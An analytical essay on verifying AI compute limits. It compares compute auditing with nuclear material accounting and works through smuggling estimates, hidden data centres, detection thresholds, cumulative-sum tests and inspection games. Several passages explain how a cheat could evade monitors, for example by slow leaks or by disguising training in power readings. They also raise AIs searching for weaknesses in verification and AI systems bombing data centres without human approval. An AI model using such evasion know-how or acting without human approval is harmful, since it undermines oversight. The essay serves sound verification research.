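If algorithms keep improving and chip fleets keep growing at recent rates, auditors will soon need to account for a developer's compute to within a few tenths of a percent. Nuclear accountants have not reached that accuracy at the plants where it would matter most, those that reprocess spent reactor fuel to extract plutonium. The IAEA expects an error there of about 1% of the plutonium handled.

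### What a 1% error means for plutonium

Spent fuel is about 1% plutonium. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which would contain about 8 tonnes of plutonium. An error of 1% gives a sigma of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

With a 5% false-alarm rate, the yearly balance raises an alarm only when the accounts are more than 132 kg short. A diverter would have to take 234 kg, or 29 significant quantities, before the chance of an alarm reached 90%. If someone took 8 kg, the chance would be 6.1%, barely above the false-alarm rate. To detect the loss of 8 kg with 90% probability, the plant would need a sigma of 2.7 kg, about a thirtieth of the expected sigma.

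### Discrepancies at Tokai and Sellafield

Operators at Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant measured less plutonium in the fuel they dissolved than the power stations had reported sending. By September 2002 the shortfall had reached 206 kg; the plant had extracted 6.9 tonnes since it opened in 1977. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reports that the government then cut the figure to 59 kg, blamed a computational error and ruled out any removal of plutonium from the plant.

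The power stations had calculated their figures with computer models of how much plutonium a reactor produces. A 2003 paper by Japan's science ministry, MEXT, on improving the plant's accounts, *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況*, lists errors in those models among the main causes of the discrepancy. The plant had also underestimated how much plutonium stuck to discarded fuel cladding, and some plutonium had decayed while the fuel waited in storage.

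A gap of 206 kg over 25 years averages about 8 kg a year, or one significant quantity, roughly enough for a bomb. A model that overestimates plutonium by about 3% every year would produce that gap, but so could a state that removed that much each year before the plant measured it. More years of data would not have distinguished the two.

Inspectors could investigate further because the plant had kept its waste, which has no equivalent for chip-hours. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the IAEA and Japan agreed in 1996 to take random samples of the highly radioactive liquid already in the storage tanks. The agency confirmed the measurement problem and remained confident that nobody had diverted any material.

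An error can also persist because people think they understand it. WISE, an anti-nuclear campaign group, describes a 70 kg gap at another Japanese plutonium plant. Officials insisted that they knew where the material was and that inspectors had verified the residues. But they admitted they had known about the gap since 1988, and they left it out of their records of the plant's total until an outside group asked about it.

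Britain's Sellafield site could not account for about 30 kg of the plutonium it handled in 2004. There was no evidence of a loss, and *Plutonium books don't balance at UK plant* (Ball, 2005) notes that the missing material might never have existed. The weapons expert Frank Barnaby replied that officials could not have proved that nobody had smuggled it out. At a plant with a sigma of 80 kg, a 30 kg gap is ordinary, so it is little evidence for or against a loss.

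When Ball's article appeared, plutonium had been leaking for about six months inside THORP, one of Sellafield's reprocessing plants, though the published gap may not have included any of it. The leak began in or before August 2004, and the operator learned of it on 20 April 2005. By then, according to Livens and Bodel's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, a broken pipe connection had released 83,000 litres of solution containing 160 kg of plutonium. All of it stayed inside a sealed cell, and the operator recovered it.

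According to the plant's safety case, staff would detect such a leak within days. But a float had stuck in the instrument that measured liquid on the cell floor, and staff managed to collect only one sample from the relevant drain between November 2003 and April 2005. That sample contained uranium, a clear sign of a leak, but the teams were confused about who should analyse the results. The nuclear accounts finally revealed the problem, although they were not designed to find leaks and the figures could take more than a month to produce after each processing campaign.

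THORP is therefore evidence for keeping even imprecise accounts, because they can reveal a large loss that other safeguards miss, though possibly late. In the eight-tonne plant, a loss of 160 kg would be two standard deviations, and a yearly balance would have a 64% chance of raising an alarm.

### How inspectors make up for the error

The IAEA also seals containers and watches rooms with cameras, which reduces the need to measure the same material again. Its electronic seals record each opening and closing. Unattended detectors monitor radiation, and software can compare their readings with the operator's declared movements of material in near real time. A broken seal gives inspectors a reason to remeasure the container, though it doesn't prove that anyone took material.

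More frequent balances make sudden theft easier to detect. Suppose the eight-tonne plant closed its books every month and the error stayed at 1% of the month's throughput. Sigma would be 6.7 kg, and inspectors would have a 90% chance of detecting a loss of about 20 kg in a single month. The real gain would be smaller, because plutonium inside the equipment is hard to measure however short the period. A theft of 8 kg spread over a year, less than 700 grams a month, would still probably not show up in the accounts. The plant depends on its seals, cameras and detectors to catch slow theft.

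Seals and cameras would work well for chips. An auditor could switch off a rack, seal its power and network connections, and count it as idle for as long as the seals stayed intact. Cameras could show whether anyone had moved the chips. Neither seals nor cameras would reveal what a running chip was computing. The closest equivalent to a radiation detector in a doorway is a device that records network traffic, as Cankaya proposes.

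### Errors in a compute ledger

The IAEA's 1% comes from operating experience at plants. Compute auditors have no comparable experience, and Larsen and Dean's 6% for a company audit is only a forecast. The likely sources of error are easier to identify than to quantify.

| Ledger entry | Errors that tend to average out | Errors that persist |
|---|---|---|
| Chip count | Miscounts during deliveries and repairs | Clusters missing from the purchase or rental records |
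| Running time | Monthly variation in jobs that crash before logging starts | Hours that jobs reserve but don't fully use |
| Idle time | Readings taken slightly too early or late | Chips logged as busy while they wait for work |
| Chip conversion | Very few | A conversion rate that is wrong for the work in question |
| Classification | Reviewers' slips on individual jobs | A rule that puts every borderline job in the same category |

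The chip count should be the most accurate entry, because an auditor can walk through the building and read serial numbers. Counting from a distance is much less reliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, cites reporting that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 of Nvidia's AI chips, but that Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 chips is 37% of the imports. Epoch AI treats this as an allegation and allows that possibly none of those chips went to China.

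The H100e total for those chips also depends on which models they were. Epoch AI counts them as about 111,000 H100e because it assumes that 80% were B200s, a newer Nvidia chip. Its figures imply that one B200 equals about 2.5 H100s, so the total could range from 50,000 H100e if all the missing chips were H100s to about 126,000 if all were B200s. The assumed mix also affects estimates of smuggling as a whole. Epoch AI's count of smuggled chips is 23% higher than that of the newsletter ChinaTalk, but its total in H100e is 47% higher because it assumes a newer mix.

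An auditor on site would know which chips the developer has, but the official conversion rate could still be wrong. Epoch AI bases its rate on the speed of 8-bit arithmetic, and some AI work depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. Suppose a developer has 400,000 H100s and 240,000 B200s, and uses 60,000 of the B200s for capabilities research. At the official rate of 2.5 H100s per B200, the developer has one million H100e and its research share is 15%. If a B200 does the work of three H100s, the share is 16.1%. The developer could keep assigning research to whichever chips the rate undervalues, so this error would not average out.

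Running time is an ambiguous measure of compute because a job can occupy a chip without keeping it busy. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, describes two ways to estimate the compute in a training run, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's parameters. Comparing the two estimates could be a way to check a declaration.

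A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data would need 6 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40% of peak speed, that takes about 42 million H100e-hours. If the log total is 50 million, the chips may have run at 33% of peak speed, or the company may have used 8 million hours for something else. The auditor could re-run part of the job to see which efficiency is realistic. Erben and colleagues warn that estimates are harder for models with complex architectures.

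Hours logged as serving customers can include idle time. In Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure, serving takes 19% of compute, or 190,000 H100e at a developer with a million. If those chips have requests to process only 70% of the time, their idle time is equivalent to 57,000 H100e. The developer could honestly log that time as serving, since the chips must be ready when customers arrive. It could also use the time for research, and the job log would look the same. However, Kimpson's current sensor detected training that shared a chip's time with inference, and electricity records might show that a supposedly quiet building was using a lot of power.

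Classifying compute as training or inference is probably the largest source of error. Erben and colleagues describe how the boundary between the two has blurred. Models now generate training data for other models, and some training methods consist largely of running the model and learning from the results. Identical computations can therefore belong in different categories, depending on what the company does with the output.

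The correct category can change after the auditor has closed the accounts, because compute used to serve customers counts as capabilities research if the company later trains on their traffic. If a company that used 19% of its March compute to serve customers decides in June to train on half of that month's traffic, its research share for March rises by 9.5 percentage points. The auditor would then have to correct the March disclosure, as Japan corrected its reports on Tokai. A regime that issued final figures every two weeks would understate research whenever a company decided to train on traffic after the figures were issued.

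A broad default rule reduces the number of judgements about what to count. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters of a deployed model, with specific exclusions. This rule suits a threshold for individual models, but a cap on research also has to cover experiments that never lead to a released model.

An auditor could measure part of the classification error with fairly little effort by giving the same random sample of jobs to two independent teams. If the teams disagreed on 10% of 400 jobs, the estimated disagreement rate would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points. This test would measure how unclear the rule is when everyone is honest, but the auditor would also need planted jobs to measure how often a well-disguised project fools both teams.

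Even modest disagreement over what counts as capabilities research matters under a cap. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company after reallocation, research outside capabilities takes 11% of compute. If a fifth of that could reasonably count as capabilities research, 2.2% of the company's compute could be classified either way, or 22,000 H100e at a developer with a million. A more accurate chip count would not reduce that uncertainty.

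### Chips that appear in no ledger

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found nothing missing. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Part of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors had been visiting.

The best evidence of how many chips can escape official records comes from smuggling. Epoch AI estimates, with 90% confidence, that the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips reached China by the end of 2025 in violation of American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

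Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways, by counting diversions from legal supply chains and by counting sales to buyers. The two totals should be roughly the same because each smuggled chip must leave a legal supply chain and then reach a buyer.

- **Diversions.** Indictments and news investigations describe cases that add up to about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI reduced this for false or exaggerated allegations and scaled it up for smuggling that nobody reported. The result is a median of about 530,000, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.
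- **Sales.** Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by sales of roughly 200 to 12,000 chips each per year. It then added an allowance for buyers who don't use middlemen. The median is about 700,000, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The combined estimate gives more weight to diversions. The two medians are close, but this is weaker support than it seems, because the ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap. Two cases account for nearly 90% of the alleged diversions: 141,000 H100e from an indictment of employees at the server maker Supermicro, and the 111,000 at Megaspeed. Most of the allegations have not been proven in court.

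The estimated total of smuggled chips depends heavily on what share of smuggling becomes known. Epoch AI assumes between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. At 10%, each known smuggled chip implies a total of ten, and at 80% it implies 1.25. Epoch AI acknowledges that it can't tell from the evidence which figure is closer to the truth.

Epoch AI's comparisons imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100e through legal imports and domestic production. A treaty inventory that relied on legal records would count only those chips, omitting 19% of the total on the low estimate, 35% on the median and 57% on the high one. Errors of that size matter much more than whether job logs are accurate to 3% or 1%.

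But smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden from the Chinese government. Selling them is legal within China, and many may be in ordinary commercial data centres. If China joined a treaty, it could order the owners to declare them. The estimate therefore measures how many chips foreign record-keepers failed to track, not the size of a covert project.

Worldwide records of AI chips have gaps. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think researchers could trace most of the rest, which would leave around a million, or 5%, unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips.

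### Finding a hidden data centre

An inspector who can't find missing chips in the records can look for the building. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how the chance of success changes with its size:

| Size of the site | Power | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
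| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning equipment |

In one test of satellite images, a classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10,000 H100e threshold rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. The threshold also applies only if nobody is trying to hide the building. If a state is hiding a site, they think even one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e cannot be ruled out.

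Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a state that already has the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000 chips, each needing about 6 MW. Twenty clusters would hold 100,000 chips, and the state could connect them for a distributed training run. Because computing power per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year, a cluster with the same computing power would need only about 2.3 MW two years later. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for data centres.

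More unusual hiding places seem less worrying. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could train AI models on 100,000 H100e under the sea, but that this would be worth the cost and delay only if concealment were its main aim. Underwater microphones might detect the site, and a state would probably have easier ways to cheat.

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how much compute a state could hide from all these methods together. In its *Plan A*, the United States and China make their deal in 2029. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, the project estimates that it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that both the diversion and the American response are competent.

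The scenario assumes the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. One branch of the scenario assumes a covert project with about 500,000. The scenario project's members disagreed about this part of the analysis and remain very uncertain about it.

Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, 3% of world compute, is above the 1.4% at the top of that range. The smuggling took place over several years under weaker enforcement, and investigators have evidence of much of it, while the Plan A estimate covers one year of diversion under policies designed to prevent it. Even so, the comparison suggests that 1.4% would be an optimistic upper limit if enforcement stayed as it has been.

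### When greater precision stops helping

A state with hidden chips could use at least those chips' compute undetected, however accurate the accounts at its declared sites were. A commenter on *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* objected that its checks would fail if a government and its companies could build data centres unknown to the verifier. The author agreed, called this an important "upstream problem", and thought the solutions were more political than technological.

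The size of the floor determines how much precision is worthwhile. Suppose the world has 20 million H100e and a state declares two million, roughly China's share according to Epoch AI's figures. If the Plan A percentages applied to that world, the state could hide between 20,000 and 280,000 H100e outside its declared sites. The table adds this to the amount the state could divert at declared sites in a month before the chance of detection there reached 90%, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

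| Error at declared sites | Diverted at declared sites | Total with 20,000 H100e elsewhere | Total with 280,000 H100e elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 176,000 | 196,000 | 456,000 |
| 1% | 59,000 | 79,000 | 339,000 |
| 0.3% | 18,000 | 38,000 | 298,000 |
| 0.1% | 6,000 | 26,000 | 286,000 |

Reducing the error from 1% to 0.1% cuts the total compute the state could hide by two-thirds if it can hide only 20,000 H100e elsewhere, but by only 16% if it can hide 280,000. In the second case, the money would probably be better spent on chip tracking, intelligence or protection for whistleblowers.

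A reasonable target is to make the amount a state could divert at declared sites about equal to the amount it could hide elsewhere. In this example, the target error is 0.34% if the state can hide 20,000 H100e and 4.8% if it can hide 280,000. The parties would therefore need to estimate how much the state could hide before deciding how accurate the ledgers should be.

Declared sites still need monitoring despite the floor, because a state that could easily divert 176,000 H100e from its known data centres would have little reason to build secret ones. Declared sites also hold most of the chips, along with the staff and equipment to run them. The floor is probably lower for a domestic cap, because a regulator can demand a company's rental contracts. More precise ledgers would therefore be more useful under a domestic cap than between rival states.

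The floor could also fall over time. TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this concentration would make it feasible to track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site. A covert project would then depend mainly on chips made before tracking began. If the world's stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, a hidden stock equal to 1.4% of the total would shrink to about 0.13% of it within two years.

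That would reduce the covert project's share without removing its chips. Tracking would therefore be most useful if it began well before an agreement. In the AI Futures Project's estimate, the diversion starts a year before the agreement.

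## How fast to detect and how many false alarms to accept

Accurate accounts are of little use if they reveal a hidden project only after it has succeeded. The IAEA ties its time limits to how quickly a state could turn diverted material into weapon parts, and Cochran's objection was that this leaves nobody any time to act. A compute regime can allow for both:

time to detect < time from diversion to an irreversible advantage − time to respond

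In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) ask for warning before a country gains "any meaningful unauthorized advantage", but they leave it to future research to determine the response. In the mathematical literature on inspections, *Timely inspection and deterrence* uses the term "critical time" for the longest delay that still meets an agreement's aims.

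Suppose a hidden project needs six months to gain a lasting lead, and the other parties need two months to agree on a response and carry it out. Detection then has to take less than four months from the first diverted chip-hour, including the time to close the accounts and check the alarm. A reporting schedule like the one used for nuclear material would take up much of that time. A state has 30 days after taking an inventory to send in its balance, and the IAEA usually gives its formal conclusions within 60 days of the end of the month in which it verified that inventory.

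### How long a hidden project would need

The shortest estimates come from Davidson, in Forethought's critique of Plan A, the proposed pause between the United States and China. If each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, the plan's hundredfold growth in compute by 2033 would shorten a year-long explosion to about two weeks. Another hundredfold growth by 2040 would shorten it to less than a day. A project that broke the deal could also immediately use algorithms that companies had published but the plan's governing body had banned. Davidson concludes that a secret project could have superintelligence within a week, so detection taking several days might come too late.

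These durations assume that the project has all the compute. The table applies the same scaling rule to smaller shares, assuming that the year-long explosion would have used all the world's compute at the start of the pause. If the explosion would have used only a tenth of that compute, each duration would be a fifth as long.

| Share of world compute | Duration in 2033 | Duration in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
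| 100% | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 10% | 10 weeks | 3 days |
| 1% | 1 year | 15 days |
| 0.1% | 5 years | 10 weeks |

A stock of chips hidden before the pause would not grow with the world's total, so it would move towards the bottom of the table over time. A project would almost certainly have to take over declared chips to finish within days. Sensors at those sites might detect the takeover within seconds, as Kimpson's did in a laboratory test, unless the cheat had already compromised them. Davidson takes that possibility seriously because a cheat could use millions of AIs as capable as human experts to look for weaknesses in the verification system.

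If detection takes seconds, most of the delay is in the response. Plan A would place each country's data centres within the other's reach and make the chips depend on encrypted "continue" messages from the rival. Davidson doubts that the rival would follow through, because both sides would lose their data centres and the cheater might already have copied its models elsewhere. A government that spent a few days deliberating could also be too late. As one possible fix, Davidson suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval.

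Other estimates leave much more time for detection. Without the stored-up compute, Davidson's example takes a year. If compute is a bottleneck, there might be no explosion, although stored-up compute could then make one possible. In Gan's examples, a follower takes 4.4 to 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Under a domestic 15% cap, 12,000 to 14,000 hidden H100e would have to run all year to cancel one month of delay, so finding them after three months would prevent most of the harm.

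A single detection deadline therefore doesn't suit compute well. Monthly or quarterly accounts are probably fast enough to detect a small leak under a domestic cap. A long pause during which compute keeps growing also requires a way to detect a large takeover of declared chips within hours, and a response that can begin without a meeting.

### What frequent checks cost

Each extra check is another chance to suspect an honest operator. If a regime covers 100 sites and checks each one every two weeks, it runs 2,600 tests a year. With a 5% false-alarm rate per check, honest operators would set off 130 alarms a year, and each site would have a 74% chance of at least one.

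To limit false alarms to one a year across all the sites, the verifier has to set the false alarm rate at 1 in 2,600 per check. That raises the threshold from 1.6 to about 3.4 sigma, and the smallest diversion that a single check detects with 90% probability from 2.9 to about 4.6 sigma. The table gives the same calculation for other schedules, with 100 sites and one false alarm a year in total.

| Each site checked | Tests a year | Threshold, in sigmas | Diversion caught with 90% probability, in sigmas | As a share of the site's compute, if the error is 3% in every period |
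|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 100 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 10.8% |
| Every month | 1,200 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 13.3% |
| Every two weeks | 2,600 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 13.9% |
| Every day | 36,500 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 15.9% |
| Every hour | 876,000 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 18.0% |

The threshold rises slowly with the number of tests, so the number of tests alone is not a strong reason to avoid daily checks. However, the last column overstates how well daily checks would work. If errors are independent from day to day, a 3% error over two weeks corresponds to 11% on a single day. A diversion would then have to take about 60% of the site's compute that day to be caught with 90% probability. Daily balances would therefore expose a diversion of most of the site's compute, but not a small one.

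The predicted false alarm rate for a high threshold also depends on the far tail of the normal curve, where honest accidents matter more than measurement error. If each site loses the log of a large job once in every hundred checks, those losses alone will cause 26 alarms a year, whatever the formula predicts. A verifier would need a long record of gaps at honest sites before trusting a threshold of 3.4 sigma.

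Sensors raise more false alarms because they test continuously. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce over 11,000 alarms an hour. This estimate is based on a single alarm, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 300 to 63,000 alarms an hour if alarms occur at random.

The only alarm also came while the chip was idle. Kimpson monitored declared inference for less than half an hour in that test and saw no alarms, but the 95% upper bound is still 6.3 false alarms an hour for each chip. To show that 100,000 chips would produce no more than one false alarm a day, a tester would need about 7.2 million chip-hours without an alarm, such as 1,000 chips running for ten months.

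A verifier could ignore isolated alarms and act only when many chips in a group raise alarms together, since a training run large enough to matter would occupy thousands of chips. This would eliminate most random false alarms, but not those with a shared cause. When Kimpson left one kind of ordinary inference work out of the reference recording, the monitor flagged all of it, so an operator that introduced a new kind of work without registering it could trigger alarms on every chip that ran it.

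Verifiers can also collect records more often than they test them. At some fuel factories under IAEA inspection, the operator regularly sends operating data, sometimes daily, to a secure electronic mailbox. Inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates and compare the plant with the latest entries. The operator has to file truthful figures each time because any of them might be checked, but only the checks can produce false alarms.

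An AI developer could similarly file its job log every hour while the auditor tested 26 random days a year. The auditor would test about six or seven days of a three-month project. It would have only a 7% chance of testing the day of a one-day burst, so the regime would still need sensors to detect such bursts.

### Adding up small discrepancies

A threshold of 3.4 sigma lets a patient cheat take one sigma every two weeks for years, because each check starts afresh. A cumulative-sum test carries the discrepancies forward. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), which concerns the monitoring of networks of AI agents, gives the standard one-sided form:

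S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + Z(t) − μ₀ − δ)

For compute, Z(t) would be the unaccounted compute in the latest period, μ₀ the normal loss at an honest site, and δ an allowance that keeps small fluctuations from building up. The verifier raises an alarm when S reaches a chosen threshold. S never falls below zero, so a developer can't use months of low unaccounted compute to offset a hidden project later.

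Suppose the allowance is half a sigma and the threshold is six sigma. If a site is short by exactly one sigma at every check, S grows by half a sigma each time and reaches the threshold at the twelfth check. An honest site would set off a false alarm about once in 2,600 checks, the same rate as the single-check test with its threshold at 3.4 sigma. The table compares the average delays of the two tests, assuming checks every two weeks and independent errors of 3%.

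| Compute diverted in each period | In sigmas | Average delay, single-check test | Average delay, cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.5 | 18 years | 2 years |
| 3% | 1 | 4 years | 6 months |
| 6% | 2 | 23 weeks | 9 weeks |
| 9% | 3 | 6 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 14% | 4.6 | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |

The cumulative sum is much better at detecting slow leaks and somewhat worse at detecting sudden ones, so it makes sense to run both tests and divide the false-alarm allowance between them. With a four-month deadline, the cumulative sum would usually catch a 6% leak in time but a 3% leak too late. To catch the 3% leak in time, the auditor would have to reduce the error.

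*Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (2016) applies tests of this kind to nuclear diversion, with one running sum for durations, another for power readings, and an alarm when either crosses its threshold. A higher threshold again reduces false alarms but delays detection, and a small added delay can make false alarms much rarer. In the compute example, raising the threshold from five to six sigma increases the average interval between false alarms from about 930 checks to about 2,600, while adding only about two checks to the time needed to find a one-sigma leak.

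Persistent bias is a problem because it raises the sum just as a leak would. If an honest developer's normal loss is half a sigma larger than the auditor assumes, the sum will reach the threshold after about two years on average. The reactor models that overestimated the plutonium sent to Tokai would have had the same effect. An alarm from this test shows that a discrepancy has persisted, but someone still has to find out why.

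Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, use a related method on simulated power readings. Their detector examines five-minute windows for signs of training, with a 1% false-alarm rate per window. If every flagged window raised an alarm, an honest site would average nearly three false alarms a day. Kimpson, Baker and Graham instead convert each window into a multiplier, below one if the readings look ordinary and above one if they look unusual. They raise an alarm when the running product passes 1,000. If the honest windows are independent, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most one in a thousand, however long the verifier watches.

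In simulations, 3 of 2,000 honest sites set off an alarm within a day. The test flagged 68% of training runs that used one strong disguise within an hour, 95% within three hours and all of them within six. Against the best disguise found, it flagged 44% within an hour and 87% within a day. A run using that disguise would need 93% more compute to train an equally good model, whether or not it was caught. The simulations rest on a model of how a data centre draws power. At real sites, false alarms could come in clusters, which would break the one-in-a-thousand guarantee.

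### How often an alarm would be right

The share of a test's alarms that are correct depends partly on how common violations are. Suppose a test has a 5% false-alarm rate, and 1% of the 2,600 site-periods in a year contain a violation just large enough for it to detect 90% of the time. The test would catch about 23 of the 26 violations but also flag about 129 of the 2,574 honest periods, so only 15% of its alarms would be correct.

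If violations occur in 10% of periods, 67% of alarms are correct, but if they occur in 0.1% of periods, less than 2% are. Nobody knows how often companies would violate a compute rule, and the rate would probably depend on the rule, since a company that has just had to move half its chips out of research has more reason to cheat than one that only has to publish how it divides its compute.

Raising the threshold to 3.4 sigma would make about nine in ten alarms correct, but the test would then catch only about 9 of the 26 violations. It would be better to keep the lower threshold and treat its alarms as reasons to ask questions.

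Suppose the auditor follows up each of the 152 alarms with another test that has the same error rates but uses independent evidence. The evidence must be independent because recalculating the balance from the same faulty log would reproduce the same error. After this second test, about 21 violations and 6 honest periods are still flagged, so a flag is now correct 77% of the time. After one more independent test, 19 violations are still flagged, and the chance that any honest period is still flagged is only a little over one in four. However, the three tests together miss seven of the original 26 violations, while the initial test alone missed three.

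### Query, recount, inspection

The IAEA has several terms for problems that do not yet amount to an accusation. An issue that needs clarification is a "safeguards implementation issue". A "discrepancy" is an inconsistency in the records, or between the records and what inspectors see. It may have an innocent explanation, but if nobody can find one, the IAEA may determine that material is missing. The IAEA immediately treats a significant gap in the material balance as a possible "anomaly", its term for something that might result from diversion.

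Kimpson proposes treating a sensor alarm in the same way, because it shows only that a chip did something other than its declared work. The monitor alarmed almost constantly when the chip ran undeclared computing unrelated to AI. An operator might also have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from the declaration. *A Neutrino Detector Design for Safeguarding Small Modular Reactors* (2023) takes a similar approach with a detector meant to detect when one of six reactors stops operating. The design aims for 5% false alarms and 10% missed detections. It does not rely on the signal alone, and its 30-day limit should leave time for further inspections.

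For compute, the follow-up could have three steps, with deadlines that fit within the overall time limit:

1. **Query.** The auditor asks the operator to explain the gap or produce the missing log, perhaps within two days.
2. **Recount.** The auditor counts the chips again and compares the log with power readings, network records or a cloud provider's invoices, perhaps within a week.
3. **Inspection.** Inspectors visit without warning, interview staff and re-run stored computations, perhaps within two more weeks.

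With checks every two weeks, if the next check caught an abrupt diversion, all three steps would take a little over five weeks. That would fit within a four-month limit, but a slow leak that took nine weeks to trigger the cumulative sum alarm would leave much less time before the limit.

The auditor should be able to start a query or a recount without anyone's approval. If a minister had to approve every question, each one would look like an accusation, and with 130 false alarms a year, most questions would never be asked. Inspections are more intrusive, and under the IAEA's usual safeguards agreements, inspectors must consult the state before a special inspection, which they can request if the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections are inadequate. A domestic regulator could order an inspection directly. Rival states would need to agree on a rule in advance, because a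 host might otherwise prolong the consultation until the time limit ran out.

A regulator, a court or the governments themselves should decide whether a violation has occurred and what to do about it. A short pause of the affected chips, which could be automatic, would allow time for an investigation before they decide. If each of the 130 false alarms stopped one site for one day, the regime would lose 130 of its 36,500 site-days a year, less than 0.4% of the compute. A rival could abuse these pauses to interrupt another country's hospitals or defences, so the parties would have to limit how often anyone could trigger one and exempt some systems.

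A system that destroys data centres automatically, like the one Davidson suggests, would bomb an innocent data centre every year if it had one false alarm a year. To keep the risk of even one mistake below 1% over a decade, with 100 sites and hourly checks, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 900 million per check. No practical trial could demonstrate a rate that low. Verifiers can accept a high false-alarm rate when the response is a question or even a day's pause, but they need better evidence for responses that are harder to reverse.

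### What it takes to deter a violation

Few violators would start a project they expected to lose. Cankaya uses the condition that the probability of detection times the penalty must exceed the gain. A large penalty therefore allows a low detection probability. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) trace this principle to the economist Gary Becker.

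That condition applies if detection comes too late to take away the gain, for example because the project has already produced a better training method. If the other parties act in time, the probability of detection only has to exceed the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. This lowers the required probability from 20% to 17% if the penalty is five times the gain, and from 91% to 48% if the penalty is only a tenth larger than the gain. Fast detection therefore matters most when penalties are modest, as they probably would be between powerful states.

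A penalty also deters a cheat only to the extent that the cheat expects it to be imposed. If a penalty is five times as large as the gain from cheating, but there is only a one in five chance that other governments will carry it out, the expected penalty equals the gain. Even certain detection would then not reliably deter a cheat that could keep what it learned. Davidson's doubts about whether a country would destroy the data centres are therefore also reasons to doubt that the threat would deter cheating.

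Game theorists have studied how an inspector should act when the other side plans around the inspections. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes two problems. If the inspector assumes that a violation will happen and wants to find it as soon as possible, the best schedule depends only on technical quantities such as detection probabilities. If the aim is to deter the violation, the model must also include how much each side values success, punishment and false alarms, which can harm both. These are political values that inspectors can't obtain by improving their instruments.

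Choosing inspection dates at random can shorten the average time a violation runs before inspectors detect it. Suppose inspectors always visit at the end of the year and can make one extra visit, and each visit reveals any violation already under way. If the extra visit is always at midyear, a cheat can start just after either visit and run for six months. If inspectors instead choose the date at random, with the right probabilities over roughly the first seven and a half months, a cheat who commits to a starting date in advance can run for an average of at most 4.4 months before detection.

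But an operator that can see the extra visit may wait for it before cheating. By tossing a coin to decide whether to start on the first day or just after the visit, it can expect six months of cheating before detection, whatever date the inspectors choose. Unpredictable timing keeps its advantage only if the operator can't tell when a check has happened, which favours sensors and replay over visits. With replay, a verifier can choose which stored computations to re-run long after the operator has committed to the records.

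The inspector does not have to keep the overall plan secret, though. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) shows that it is natural for an inspector to move first by announcing a strategy and committing to it. Without that commitment, inspectors who believe everyone is complying will be tempted to save money by skipping checks, and operators can anticipate this. Committing to test at a rate just high enough to make cheating unprofitable gives operators a reason to comply. The inspector should announce the rate and the tolerance, but not the inspection dates or which records will be examined. This is a good argument for fixing the tolerance in advance, even if politicians choose the number.

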